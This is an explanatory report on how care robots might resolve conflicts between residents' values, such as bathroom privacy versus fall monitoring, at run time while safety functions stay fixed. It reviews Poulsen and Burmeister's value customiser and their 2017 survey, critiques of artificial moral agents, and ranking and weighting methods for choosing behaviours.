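# How Robots Can Resolve Value Conflicts at Run Time While Safety Functions Stay Fixed

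## Why a care robot cannot satisfy every value at once

A care robot takes over one or more of a human carer's tasks, such as delivering medicine, helping a patient wash or watching for accidents. Developers intend these robots mainly for older people, in care homes and private homes, as the number of people who need care rises and the number of carers falls. The robots work in bedrooms and bathrooms, where protecting a person's health often means she gives up some privacy or independence. The robot may have several reasonable options, none of which gives her everything she cares about.

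A care-home resident who is at risk of falling goes into the bathroom. Her care robot can follow her in and watch by camera (behaviour A), wait outside the door and listen for a fall (behaviour B), or leave and report nothing (behaviour C).

Behaviour A serves her health because the camera shows a fall at once and the robot can call for help. It also harms her privacy, and the harm extends beyond the few minutes of filming. According to HRI Value Compass' *Privacy*, part of an online guide for robot designers, people who live with a robot may feel watched even when it is not monitoring them, and may start to behave as they think an observer would find acceptable. The page also lists the worry that a remote operator could see highly private moments in the home.

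Behaviour C does the reverse by leaving the resident alone in the room. Focus groups behind the guide suggested that people may want guaranteed time without a robot present, even a robot they can switch off. But if she falls, she lies there until somebody happens to come by. Behaviour B gives her some privacy and some protection. The microphone will pick up a heavy fall but may miss a slow slide down the wall, and it also picks up bathroom sounds, which are private too.

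The resident may well want both privacy and protection. *Privacy and safety*, a research summary from the Australian aged-care body ARIIA, reports that many older adults worried that robots could watch people, yet found it useful that a robot could call the emergency services.

A *value* is a standard by which one behaviour counts as better than another, such as health, privacy or dignity. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) gives two more exact definitions. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as deeply held beliefs, tied to emotion, that motivate people towards goals such as independence and guide their judgement across many situations. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that to call something good is to claim that it has other properties that give us reasons to act towards it in certain ways. Abbo and her colleagues adopt Scanlon's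 definition for their work on human-robot interaction because it imposes fewer constraints. It fits the bathroom example well enough, since a closed door lets the resident undress unseen, and that is a reason for the robot to stay outside.

A, B and C are *candidate behaviours*, the actions open to the robot at a given moment. A *value conflict* occurs when no candidate behaviour fully satisfies every value that applies. *Run time* is when the robot is operating, and *design time* is when people are building and configuring it. A *safety function* is a function whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury, such as stopping before a collision, so the term is narrower than safety as a value. The robot has to stop short of the resident's feet whichever of the three behaviours it carries out, and her privacy does not change that requirement.

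### Two senses of concealment

*Observation* here means that the robot watches, senses or records a person, usually to protect her health. Its opposite, *concealment*, has two senses that are easy to confuse.

In the first sense, a person is out of the robot's sight. Behaviour B hides the resident from the camera, and behaviour C hides her from every sensor. People also keep themselves out of sight. *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors*, by Caine, Šabanović and Carter, reports an experiment in which older adults acted to protect their privacy when they interacted with monitoring devices, including a camera and a stationary robot.

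In the second sense, the robot has the information but other people do not get it. *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) discusses an invented case that researchers put to focus groups of older people and carers in Britain, France and the Netherlands. Louis is 75 and falls regularly. He usually gets himself up, and he does not let the robot alert the relatives who care for him. After one fall he could not get up for some time and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to provide the extra care. They and the other family carers now want to reprogram the robot to alert them when he falls.

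Concealing the resident from the robot's sensors and concealing information from the staff fail in different ways. If the robot cannot see or hear the resident, a fall may go undetected. In Louis's case, the robot could raise the alarm, but his instruction prevents it. A robot could also follow the resident into the bathroom, watch her throughout and delete the pictures once she was safely out. Its sensors would not be restricted, but nearly everything they recorded would be hidden from the staff.

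There are also intermediate ways of sharing information. In another scenario, the robot has been prompting Marie, a 78-year-old woman with leg ulcers, to move around, and she is not honest with her nurse about how much she moves. One professional carer suggested that Marie and the nurse could look at a printout together, which would be less invasive than having the robot report on her.

### Why designers cannot settle every conflict in advance

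People differ, so no single rule for what the robot does at bathroom doors will suit everyone, although it would be simplest for designers to set one in advance. *A New Design Approach and Framework for Elderly Care Robots* (Poulsen, Burmeister and Tien, 2018) describes a robot that bathes a patient. A designer might have it close a curtain around the bath to protect the patient's dignity. One patient will be grateful. Another dislikes enclosed spaces, feels uneasy alone with a machine she does not understand, or wants to talk to her partner in the doorway. A third is afraid of drowning where no human carer can see her.

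Designers also cannot safely take the carers' view as a guide to the patient's. *Attitudes, Privacy, and Adoption Barriers in the AgeTech Sector* (Wrigley, 2026) reports US surveys in which 43.9% of caregivers but only 28.5% of older adults were comfortable with an AI companion that has a camera.

Patients' values also shift as they age, have new experiences and get used to new technology, as Poulsen and colleagues point out. Citing earlier work on assistive devices, Poulsen and Burmeister (2019) note in *Overcoming carer shortages with care robots* that dementia can alter both personality and values as it progresses. A setting that suited the resident when she moved in may be wrong two years later. Jenkins and Draper suggest letting older people decide in advance what happens to information about them, and reviewing those decisions at intervals.

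Circumstances vary even when a resident's wishes are steady. A resident who normally wants the robot well away from the bathroom may want it close by on the morning after a new tablet has made her dizzy. Drawing on medical ethics, Poulsen and Burmeister describe good care as "determinative in practice", meaning that carers work out what is right while caring for a particular person. A nurse may have a duty to help others, but she cannot work out from that duty alone when, how, how much or whom to help.

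In the paper's example, a robot brings medicine to a patient's door. She has woken late and is getting out of bed half dressed, but the robot has no information about that. If she values privacy most, it knocks. If she values independence most, it also knocks, and does not call a human carer. If she values company most and cares little about privacy, it lets itself in. The task is the same each time, but the right behaviour depends on the patient's priorities.

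A serious objection is that designers could simply write more rules. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies to critics of machine ethics, the field concerned with how machines might behave ethically. In one reply, Alejandro Rosas argues that the robots of the day needed no moral reasoning. He says a patient's needs, including her requests, are facts that a healthcare robot can respond to with rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x". The programmers rely on ethical principles when they write the rules, so the robot only has to get the facts right.

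This works for a cash machine, Rosas's comparison, and probably for much routine care. But he allows that a robot that has to make a patient feel cared for may need some moral reasoning of its own to reach a compromise between her healthcare and her feelings. The bathroom case seems to be an example. A rule for every combination of values and circumstances would also be hard to write. The sample patient Poulsen and Burmeister describe has seven values, which can be ranked in 5,040 different orders, even before considering the time of day or the new tablets. It is far easier to write one procedure that reads the patient's order and applies it to the situation. Designers who do this settle how the robot will choose but leave the choice itself to run time.

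### Faults and unknown facts

A robot may do the wrong thing because it is broken rather than because it faces a value conflict. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor imagines a program that stores years as two digits and so treats dates after 2000 as earlier than dates in the late twentieth century. The program did no harm before 2000 but does harm afterwards. Nobody needs to weigh one value against another to see that someone should correct the code.

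Fabio Fossa, another of Poulsen's co-authors, describes a robot that feeds and hydrates a very weak patient without ever hurting her. Her judgement is sound, and she decides to stop eating and let herself die. The robot keeps feeding her. Every part of it is working as its designers intended, so an engineer would find no fault, yet there is plainly a moral problem.

Missing information is also different from a value conflict. Rosas discusses Corti, a system that listens to emergency calls and estimates whether someone is having a heart attack. Everyone agrees about what should happen if someone is. The hard part is detecting the heart attack, and a more accurate system would solve that. But if the robot is certain that Louis has fallen, the only question left is whether to tell his relatives, and better sensors would not help settle it.

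If the robot could tell beforehand that the resident would not fall in the bathroom today, it would have no reason to follow her in, and most of the conflict between her safety and her privacy would disappear. But the robot can only find out how she is by observing her, and she may object to being observed. Better fall prediction would therefore reduce the conflict without removing it, particularly if the prediction came from watching her all day.

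### Choosing at run time, with safety functions left out

One solution is for the robot to choose among values at run time, following the priorities of the person it is caring for. Its safety functions stay outside that choice, so no set of priorities can switch them off.

Moor's classification of ethical machines has names for the two parts. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. Examples include devices that warn pilots when they are near the ground and cash machines that check the available funds before paying out. An *explicit ethical agent* can process ethical information about a variety of situations, determine what to do, and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor also has a weaker category, for anything whose actions have ethical consequences, and a stronger one, for beings with consciousness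 and free will, such as normal adult humans. A robot that stops before it hits someone is an implicit ethical agent. A robot that selects behaviour B because this resident cares a great deal about privacy is at least a modest candidate for an explicit one.

In his part of the 2019 replies, Adam Poulsen builds on Moor's claim that one machine can be more than one type of agent. His example is a self-driving wheelchair. An impatient user can take over the steering and speed, which gives her more independence. If she is about to hit something or someone, the wheelchair locks her out of the controls and goes back to driving itself. Poulsen thinks explicit ethical choice should never supersede safe design. He would confine that choice to situations that designers have set out beforehand and keep it out of some machines altogether, such as surgical robots, because a robot that changed its behaviour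 for ethical reasons halfway through an operation could injure the patient.

When Poulsen wrote this, explicit ethical agents were still mostly an idea. Alan Winfield, who contributed to the same replies, knew of none in real-world use in 2019, only a handful of laboratory prototypes.

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, also concedes that the difference between an implicit and an explicit agent may in some cases be only a matter of degree. A robot that looks up a resident's preference for privacy and then follows a fixed rule could reasonably be called either. Which label applies may not matter much for protecting people, since what counts is whether the lookup can affect the brakes.

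What belongs on the safety side is obvious for the wheelchair but much less so for the bath, because Poulsen and colleagues include the robot's cameras. The cameras monitor whether the patient's head stays above water, and the robot keeps an arm ready to pull her up. To protect her privacy, the robot only looks away and deletes the video a few hours later. If a designer reasoned the same way about the resident who might fall, the camera would count as part of safety, so the robot would always follow her into the bathroom and could no longer choose B or C.

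## Separating fixed values from adjustable ones

Poulsen and Burmeister would not let the robot adjust anything that counts as safety, so it matters in practice whether the bath camera does. They divide a patient's values into two groups, which they call intrinsic and extrinsic. This report calls them fixed and adjustable. Designers secure a *fixed value* in advance, and the robot may not trade it away at run time. An *adjustable value* is one whose priority may differ between people and change while the robot is working. Poulsen and Burmeister first called the scheme the *attentive framework* and a robot designed by it an Attento. The design approach later took the name *Values in Motion Design* because it assumes that people's values keep changing.

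### What designers should decide

The scheme comes from the idea in care ethics that carers work out what is right while they are caring. Poulsen and Burmeister argue that a robot that takes over part of a carer's job must be able to do something similar.

In *value sensitive design*, designers find out what matters to the people a technology will affect and build the technology around it. The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe adapted the method to care robots in 2013. In her version, designers start with a detailed description of a real care task, such as lifting or bathing, and look for the values in it. They compare how a human carer and a robot would serve those values, then decide what the robot should be able to do. Poulsen and Burmeister keep most of this method, but they object that designers end up making trade-offs that should be left to the patient and the robot, and that the method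 gives the robot no way to make any itself.

They do not want patients to control everything, though. The law requires a nurse to keep her patient safe, and she decides only how to do it. Similarly, designers should set the speed of a robot's arm, and no patient's preference should change it at run time.

In their 2018 design paper, Poulsen and colleagues give designers a table for sorting the values in each care task. Experts describe how a human carer and a robot would each do the task, and list every value that comes up. The fixed values are identified from regulations, nursing codes and healthcare standards, and the rest are adjustable. Designers then choose hardcoded parts that will always secure each fixed value, and design behaviours that the robot can choose between for each adjustable value. These behaviours may contradict one another. For example, a bathing robot could have one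 routine for closing the curtain and another for leaving it open, and pick one when it knows who is in the bath.

Older people and carers join in only after the experts have finished. At a workshop, they can add adjustable values and change the design to suit them, but no step lets them decide which values are fixed.

It is also uncertain how easily engineers could use such a procedure. *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a Delft University of Technology thesis, applied van Wynsberghe's method at a commercial robotics company to software that steers a robot politely around people. It concludes that the method is still a theoretical model and lacks the practical tools engineers need.

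### How the value customiser works

Poulsen, Burmeister and Kreps describe two parts of the robot's software in *The Ethics of Inherent Trust in Care Robots for the Elderly*. The safety and component control system manages the fixed values and holds settings such as the arm's speed. The *value customiser* handles the adjustable values at run time. The robot may not rank one fixed value above another or let an adjustable value outrank a fixed one. Poulsen's self-driving wheelchair, which takes the controls back from a user who is about to hit something, follows the same principle.

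The customiser uses a *value priority list*, the robot's stored ranking of one patient's adjustable values. The sample list has five bands. Social connectedness is in the first, labelled "most valued", followed by independence and autonomy in the second, respect in the third, consent and privacy in the fourth, labelled "less valued", and dignity in the fifth.

The robot has four ways of confirming that the list is right:

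1. It asks the patient or her guardian.
2. It takes note of what either of them tells it about her values without being asked.
3. It confers with her other carers.
4. It checks its own interpretation of what she values.

The robot adds whatever it learns to the list. It also has to learn what she means by each value, since dignity might mean a closed curtain to one person and being addressed formally to another. Poulsen and Burmeister do not rank the four, so a robot would need another rule for when its patient and guardian disagree.

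When the robot has to act, it observes the situation and works out which of the patient's adjustable values are relevant. It then looks up their ranking in the list and selects a behaviour, considering the highest-ranked value first.

Poulsen and Burmeister rely on LIDA, a computer model of the mind based on the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory of consciousness, to do the observing and evaluating. They say a robot without this "computational consciousness" could be dangerous. If told to provide good care, it might take that to mean preventing harm, and confine patients to their beds so they couldn't hurt themselves by walking. The danger is real, but a rule against confining people would also address it. The chapter with Kreps more modestly treats the "consciousness" as a detailed model of how an agent perceives its surroundings, and allows designers to use any other software that can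 do the job.

### Knocking or going in

In one example of how the customiser works, a robot arrives with medicine while its patient is half dressed. The fixed value is her wellbeing, and the robot serves it by getting her to take the medicine. The robot assumes that she is awake, and it can knock or let itself in.

The robot knocks when privacy is at the top of a patient's list of values. It also knocks when independence is at the top, but first it evaluates and rejects the option of calling a human carer. When social connectedness is at the top, the robot goes in and reminds the patient to take her medicine. This patient enjoys unexpected visits from staff and other patients, and privacy and dignity are near the bottom of her list.

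Poulsen and Burmeister add that if privacy or dignity had been "highly valued", the robot would most likely have knocked, or asked another patient or a carer to go in. This is puzzling if the robot considers the top value first, because social connectedness would still be at the top and going in would still serve it. Evidently a lower-ranked value can sometimes change the outcome, but Poulsen and Burmeister do not give a rule for when.

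The scenario is also written so that the patient's wellbeing is secure in every version. It shows a robot choosing among adjustable values while a fixed value is safe, but not what the robot should do if the patient sleeps through the knock and misses her dose.

### The 2017 study

Poulsen and Burmeister tested the idea in two stages in 2017. In June and July they showed a design for an Attento robot that delivers medicine, with three scenarios, to a registered nurse, a robotics academic, a computer ethicist and a computer scientist. Three of the four agreed that it was sensitive to patients' values and would deliver good, customised care. The reviewers disagreed about whether it was acceptable, and all four objected to the robot providing comfort.

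The nurse would trust the robot if a human nurse or care assistant checked it until it had earned that trust. The roboticist would not, partly because he or she wanted people to keep control of prescribing. They also worried about confirming the patient's values. The computer scientist thought a robot that constantly checked its understanding with the patient could become "insufferable".

The experts disliked the robot's attempts to persuade patients, which included bringing the medicine to the patient's mouth. The nurse pointed out that professional standards rule out threats, intimidation, misdirection and lying. The ethicist suggested having the robot stand in front of the television instead, but Poulsen and Burmeister thought this might also be intimidating. Poulsen and Burmeister removed the persuasion before the next stage, so the survey did not measure how hard people think a robot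 may push a patient towards a fixed goal.

The survey ran online in August and September. Of the 102 respondents recruited through social media, 50 finished. They read two scenarios and imagined themselves as the older person. Each time the top value changed, they answered the same two questions: whether the robot had respected the way they wanted to be treated and behaved appropriately, and whether they would trust its decision.

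| Scenario | Top value | Felt respected (yes / no / undecided) | Trusted the decision (yes / no / undecided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomy | 45 / 2 / 3 | 40 / 4 / 6 |
| 1 | Respect | 40 / 5 / 5 | 30 / 13 / 7 |
| 1 | Dignity | 20 / 25 / 5 | 35 / 11 / 4 |
| 2 (the bedroom door) | Privacy | 45 / 3 / 2 | 48 / 2 / 0 |
| 2 (the bedroom door) | Independence | 41 / 3 / 6 | 39 / 7 / 4 |
| 2 (the bedroom door) | Social connectedness | 38 / 10 / 2 | 37 / 9 / 3 |

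On average, 38 of the 50 people said yes to each question. In the dignity case, however, only 20 felt respected and 25 did not, yet 35 trusted the decision. At least ten people therefore trusted the decision of a robot that they felt had not respected them. When respect was the top value, 40 felt respected but only 30 trusted the decision. Asking people whether they trust a robot's decision is therefore a poor substitute for asking whether it treated them well. Poulsen and Burmeister left the first scenario out of their article for lack of space, so the article gives the dignity figures without describing the behaviour that upset people.

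The bedroom door results also support customising less than they appear to. A robot that always knocked would have done the same thing in the privacy and independence versions, which scored better. Only the social version required the robot to adapt, and ten people felt it behaved badly there. The study had no always-knocking robot for comparison.

In questions outside the scenarios, 66% of those who finished said they were likely or very likely to accept and use the robot. Only 20% would trust it inherently, while 66% said they would first need to understand how it makes decisions. 82% wanted to be able to change how it makes decisions.

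Respondents judged a written description of a robot that nobody had built. In the description, the robot already knew what the patient valued, so the study did not test whether a robot could find that out. Only 12 of those who finished were aged between 50 and 79. Poulsen, Burmeister and Kreps emphasize that 34% of this older group would trust the robot inherently, compared with 16% of younger people, and suggest that some older people may be desperate enough to accept any help. But 34% of 12 is four people, and the gap would have disappeared if two of them had answered differently.

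The study shows that many people like the idea of a robot that adapts to them. Poulsen and colleagues overstated this result in 2018 when they wrote that the study had proved the framework valid.

### Where the line falls

Fixed and adjustable values are harder to separate than the table suggests. Privacy is adjustable for the medicine robot, but the 2019 article makes it a fixed value for bathing, alongside hygiene and safety. It seems reasonable for the sorting to depend on the task, since a person has more to lose from being seen in the bath than from a visitor at the door. But the task alone does not settle the matter, because the 2018 paper, by the same authors, makes both privacy and emergency help adjustable in the bath. The 2019 article lists emergency help among the fixed values of care.

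When a resident is at risk of falling in the bathroom, what the robot does depends largely on which values are fixed. If safety is fixed and includes camera monitoring, the robot must go in with her every time. If privacy is fixed and rules out cameras in bathrooms, the robot must stay outside, even if she wants it to watch her after two bad falls. If both are fixed, they conflict, and the robot has no authority to resolve the conflict. Designers would have to settle it in advance for every resident, which Poulsen and Burmeister set out to avoid.

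Separating fixed values from adjustable ones is hard partly because Poulsen and Burmeister use several tests for what should be fixed. They ask whether a value is an end of care or only a means to it, whether professional codes and regulations require it, and whether it would be unsafe to let patients decide. These tests can give different results. For example, Poulsen and Burmeister accept that designers should fix some values that are only means.

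Codes can also cover more than safety. Poulsen, Fosch-Villaronga and Burmeister (2020), in *Cybersecurity, value sensing robots for LGBTIQ+ elderly*, describe a code of conduct for robotics engineers that the European Parliament proposed in 2017, which called for respect for people's dignity and privacy as well as their safety. An expert who consulted it could reasonably fix all three values for every task, leaving the customiser much less to adjust.

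The same paper reports interviews with 17 LGBTIQ+ Australians aged 65 or over. Many feared discrimination and valued privacy highly. One interviewee, aged 65, said they sometimes wanted to go back into the closet and hide to stay safe. Privacy is partly a form of protection for that person, so it would be a mistake for a robot to treat it as a mere preference. The paper also criticises open-door policies that let healthcare staff enter a person's room with little warning, although the sociable patient in the bedroom scenario enjoys this. But another interviewee, who had found a woman who had been on her kitchen floor for nearly 12 hours, wanted a robot that could raise the alarm after a fall.

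These interviews belong to a project on "value sensing robots", robots that would decide on the spot within limits set by duty of care, professional ethics and law. *Value sensing robots* (2020) calls the values found in the interviews "instrumental", meaning valuable as a means to an end. One of the most important for this group was "no special attention in care". A robot designed to treat each person differently could conflict with this value, particularly if other residents can see the difference.

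### Whether patients could see the reasoning

Most respondents wanted to understand the robot's decisions and be able to change how it made them. Poulsen and Burmeister doubt that patients could do either with an Attento, because it is "conscious". They say patients could examine a robot that followed strict rules, but its standard of good care would then come from theory rather than from the practice of caring.

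Poulsen, Burmeister and Tien (2018) argue in *Care Robot Transparency Isn't Enough for Trust* that transparency matters less than it seems. Patients come to trust a nurse without inspecting her thoughts, by dealing with her and seeing that she consistently gives good care, and they could come to trust a robot in the same way. The study's respondents asked for transparency only when they did not know the details of the situation. Poulsen and colleagues conclude that roboticists should make care robots more sociable.

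The argument does not answer the respondents' request, although experience does build trust between people. A patient can also ask a nurse why she did something and complain to the nurse's manager. A pleasant manner might also lead people to trust a robot that makes poor decisions. Alan Winfield sets a more useful standard in the replies to critics that Poulsen and colleagues collected. He says an older person should be able to ask her robot why it just did something and get a plain answer, and that a robot that makes ethical choices should also be able to tell her what it would do if she fell.

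Much of the difficulty comes from using LIDA, which the framework does not require. The value priority list is short enough to print on a card. If patients could read the list, correct it and see which entry led the robot to knock, they would have much of what the respondents asked for.

### Would a safe robot be enough?

A different objection is that a care robot doesn't need a value customiser. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) question the case for robots that reason morally about matters beyond safety and security without a human's input at the time. Poulsen and Burmeister adapted van Wynsberghe's own design method, which is consistent with this critique because both leave moral decisions to people.

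Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that many machines can hurt people, and that engineers have always responded by adding safety features or restricting where people use the machines. Lift doors have sensors, for example, and people don't normally take chainsaws into daycare centres. A machine can also work in a morally serious setting without having a moral role, just as a therapy dog in a care home must be trained to be safe and reliable but isn't expected to reason about ethics. Calling a machine "moral" invites people to believe that it cares about them. They would call such machines safe robots instead, and they want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason ethically.

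This is a convincing argument about preventing injury, and Poulsen agrees that safe design should come first. But knocking and going in are both safe, and the customiser exists to choose between them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins themselves say that ethics cannot be reduced to safety. Fabio Fossa replies that, if so, moral questions must remain after a robot has been made safe, and the label "safe robot" does not cover them. Poulsen says that residents would have a better experience with a therapy dog if it could understand each resident's values and act on them.

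The philosopher Paul Formosa and the computer scientist Malcolm Ryan try to say exactly when safety is too little. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, describe three kinds of case:

- Doing nothing would allow harm, as when a robot that would never push anyone into a river leaves a person who has fallen in to drown.
- The robot has to weigh one person's safety against another's.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses her medicine.

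Poulsen and Burmeister also require that handing the decision to a human be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. A care robot, unlike a toaster, will sometimes meet this condition, but perhaps less often than they assume. Staff could ask the resident at breakfast what she wants the robot to do at the bathroom door, and the robot could follow her answer. Cases are harder when nobody thought to ask about them beforehand and nobody is available to ask when they arise.

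Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe an older person at home who asks her robot for a fourth glass of wine. They use the example to show how unclear the right answer can be, and therefore how hard it would be to program a "good" robot. Formosa and Ryan answer that a relative would usually fetch the wine, because people do not normally override each other's choices for the sake of health. The example seems to count against van Wynsberghe and Robbins, because the robot has to either fetch the glass or not. Even a designer who gives it no moral reasoning has to choose which, and makes that choice for everyone who owns the robot.

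As for the moratorium, Winfield thought in 2019 that it was premature, because nobody had begun to develop such robots commercially.

### Hard and soft ethics

Law can also determine which values are fixed. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) applies the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics to software that monitors its surroundings and changes its own behaviour while it runs. *Hard ethics* consists of the non-negotiable constraints that come from law, regulation and safety requirements, which together define the permitted behaviours. *Soft ethics* concerns choices among those behaviours, where several may be defensible and people may reasonably disagree.

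Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. Aviation safety rules and airspace regulations are hard constraints. The soft question is how much data quality the drone should give up to protect nearby residents' privacy or avoid disturbing wildlife. The answer may change with the season, the place and the community's views.

Autili and colleagues draw a line much like the one between fixed and adjustable values, but they use a different test. Poulsen and Burmeister sort values by what a care task is ultimately for, while Autili and colleagues sort them by what the rules demand, which is easier to check. Their test also allows a single value to be partly fixed and partly adjustable. For example, a data-protection law might forbid the robot to keep bathroom video, while the resident could still choose whether it waits inside or outside the door. In the table that Poulsen and colleagues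 give designers, privacy has to go in one column or the other. The weakness of the legal test is that anything legislators and regulators have overlooked becomes adjustable, however much a patient might want it fixed.

Inside the envelope, Autili and colleagues want designers to treat people's ethical preferences as requirements that the system collects and revises at run time. Designers would specify how the system acquires, represents, updates and enforces preferences, but not the preferences themselves. They warn that even a clearly stated preference can have more than one reasonable interpretation. A resident who says she likes her privacy may mean that she wants no cameras, or that she wants no visitors.

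Two of their demands go beyond the attentive framework. The system should record the preferences, constraints and circumstances behind each adaptation, so that people can later check that it stayed within the law and see what it traded away. Respondents who wanted to understand the robot could consult this record. The system should also be able to negotiate among several people and consider those who are affected by its behaviour but take no part in the negotiation. An Attento consults only one patient's list at a time.

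Autili and colleagues say they offer research questions, not a concrete solution. They do not specify how a system should turn a person's preferences into a single behaviour, and Poulsen and Burmeister specify only that the system considers the highest value first.

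## Choosing by ranking or weighing values

A robot can use a resident's priorities to choose one behaviour in five steps. It lists the candidate behaviours, scores each one on each value, combines the scores, acts on the result, and updates the scores or priorities when it learns something new. Civil servants compare public projects in much the same way and call the method multi-criteria decision analysis. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) explains how to do it and where it tends to go wrong.

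The guide separates how well an option performs, a question for evidence and experts, from how much people care about that performance. The same division makes sense for a robot. Engineers can measure how often its microphone fails to detect a fall, but only the resident can say how much she minds being heard.

The scores below are invented to illustrate the case of the resident at risk of falling in the bathroom. They run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the health oversight score measures how likely the robot is to notice that she needs help.

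| Behaviour | Privacy | Health oversight | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: go in and watch by camera | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B: wait outside and listen | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C: leave and report nothing | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

### Three ways to combine the scores

Let sᵢ(b) be the score of behaviour b on value i, where value 1 is the resident's highest priority.

*Strict ranking*, or lexicographic ordering, means choosing by the top value first and using lower values only to break ties. The robot starts with K₀, the full set of candidate behaviours, and repeats one step for each value in turn:

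Kᵢ = the behaviours in Kᵢ₋₁ with the highest sᵢ(b)

The robot picks C if privacy ranks first and A if oversight ranks first. In both cases the top value is enough to decide, so the robot never considers the second.

*Weighted scoring* means multiplying each behaviour's score on each value by a weight and choosing the highest total:

V(b) = w₁s₁(b) + w₂s₂(b) + … + wₙsₙ(b)

The weights add up to 1. With equal weights, A totals 0.43, B 0.67 and C 0.63, so the robot picks B.

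A *floor* is a minimum score on one value that a behaviour must reach before the robot considers it. With a floor f on value j, the robot starts from a smaller set and then ranks or weighs what is left:

K₀ = the behaviours with sⱼ(b) ≥ f

Suppose privacy ranks first and oversight has a floor of 0.5. The floor rules out C, and B then beats A on privacy by 0.7 to 0.1.

Weights can give a result that looks wrong at first. With weights of 0.2 for privacy, 0.6 for oversight and 0.2 for independence, the robot picks B even though A does better on oversight. B scores 0.64, against 0.62 for A and 0.42 for C. A gains 0.18 over B on oversight but loses 0.20 on the other two values combined. If those two share the remaining weight equally, oversight needs a weight above 0.625 before the robot picks A and goes in with its camera.

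A resident who says that oversight "matters most" could therefore get A or B, depending on whether the designer treats her statement as a ranking or a weight. The value priority list records only an order, which is enough for strict ranking but not for weighting. Poulsen and Burmeister expected a lower-ranked value such as dignity to keep the robot out of the bedroom, but the robot would need weights or a minimum level for dignity to do this.

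### What each method takes for granted

Strict ranking needs the least information, because the robot only has to know which behaviour is best on each value, not by how much. However, it ignores large losses on lower-ranked values. If a thicker door raised B's privacy score to 0.99, a privacy-first robot would still pick C, giving up 0.5 of oversight to gain 0.01 of privacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that the philosopher James Griffin calls this relation "trumping", meaning that any amount of one value, however small, outranks any amount of the other. Few residents probably rank bathroom privacy over oversight in this way.

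One fix is to treat near-equal scores as ties. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a ranking in which all options within a set tolerance of the best score on one value are then compared on the next value. With a tolerance of 0.35 on privacy, B and C count as tied, and the robot picks B because it scores better on oversight.

Weighted scoring takes every loss into account, but it needs a common scale. A given gain in privacy has to be worth a definite amount of oversight, so the scores must reflect how strongly people prefer one option to another as well as which they prefer. The designer's choice of scale can also change the result. With a weight of 0.65 on oversight and 0.175 on each of the other values, the robot picks A using the scores in the table, by 0.655 to 0.635. If the designer instead sets the worst behaviour on each value to 0 and the best to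 1, as is common, the robot picks B with the same weights, by 0.66 to 0.65.

For this reason the Government Analysis Function warns against asking people how important a value is in the abstract. People tend to give a very high weight to any value with a name like "safety", even when the best and worst options hardly differ on it. Its guide recommends *swing weighting*, in which people judge how much it matters to move from the worst available option to the best on each value. A resident with a fall sensor in her bathroom floor might care a lot about oversight but still give it a low weight, because the robot's choice would have little effect on how much oversight she gets.

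Adding up weighted scores is also valid only if the trade-off between two values does not depend on a third. The guide suggests listening for the answer "it depends". For example, a resident might accept the camera if the robot lets her manage by herself, but not if it keeps stepping in to help. Her trade-off between privacy and oversight would then depend on how much independence she has, and no single set of weights would describe it.

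If B scored 0.5 on all three values, no set of weights would pick it, even though it would be the only behaviour without a very low score and many people would choose it for that reason. The average of A's and C's scores is 0.55 for privacy, 0.5 for oversight and 0.55 for independence. This is at least as good as B on every value, so either A or C always has a higher total. Privacy-first ranking with an oversight floor of 0.5 would select B.

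The floor's weakness is that whoever sets it may in effect be making the choice. A robot that ranks privacy first chooses C if the oversight floor is 0.1 or less, B if it is above 0.1 and up to 0.6, and A if it is above 0.6 and up to 0.9. Above 0.9, no behaviour qualifies and the robot needs another rule. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a version that avoids this problem by replacing each score with min(τ, score), where τ is the floor. Scores above the floor count as equal, so the next value decides between them. If every option falls short, the robot takes the one that comes closest.

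### Options that nobody can rank

If a resident thinks hard about B and C and still can't say which is better, they aren't necessarily equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test for this called the small improvement argument. If B and C were equal, any small improvement to B, such as a microphone that filters out private sounds, would make it better than C. If she still can't rank them after the improvement, they were not equal. Such options are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

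Weighted scoring cannot represent this, because two totals are either equal or one is higher. *The Specification Trap* (2025) takes the strong view, based on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's work, that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so there are no correct weights to discover. The philosopher Ruth Chang makes a related criticism, summarised in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, that technologists assign weights, look at the results, and adjust the weights until the results seem acceptable. If a designer did this until the robot picked B, the final weights would show only that the designer preferred B.

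Not everyone accepts that incommensurable options exist. Some philosophers think people don't know enough about the options to compare them, and others think "better" is a vague word, like "bald". Chang thinks many such options are comparable because they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

According to *The Specification Trap*, the usual technical response is to stop forcing every option into one order and keep the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options that no other option *dominates*. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. This rules out bad options, such as standing in the bathroom with a dirty camera lens, which would invade the resident's privacy as much as A while letting the robot see less. But A, B and C are all on the frontier, and the robot still has to choose one when the resident gets up.

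The economist Amartya Sen argues that a choice is justified if no alternative is better, so the robot could pick any of the remaining behaviours. This seems acceptable when they are close in value, but less so when one of them leaves an unsteady person alone. Asking the resident beforehand at least lets her make the choice.

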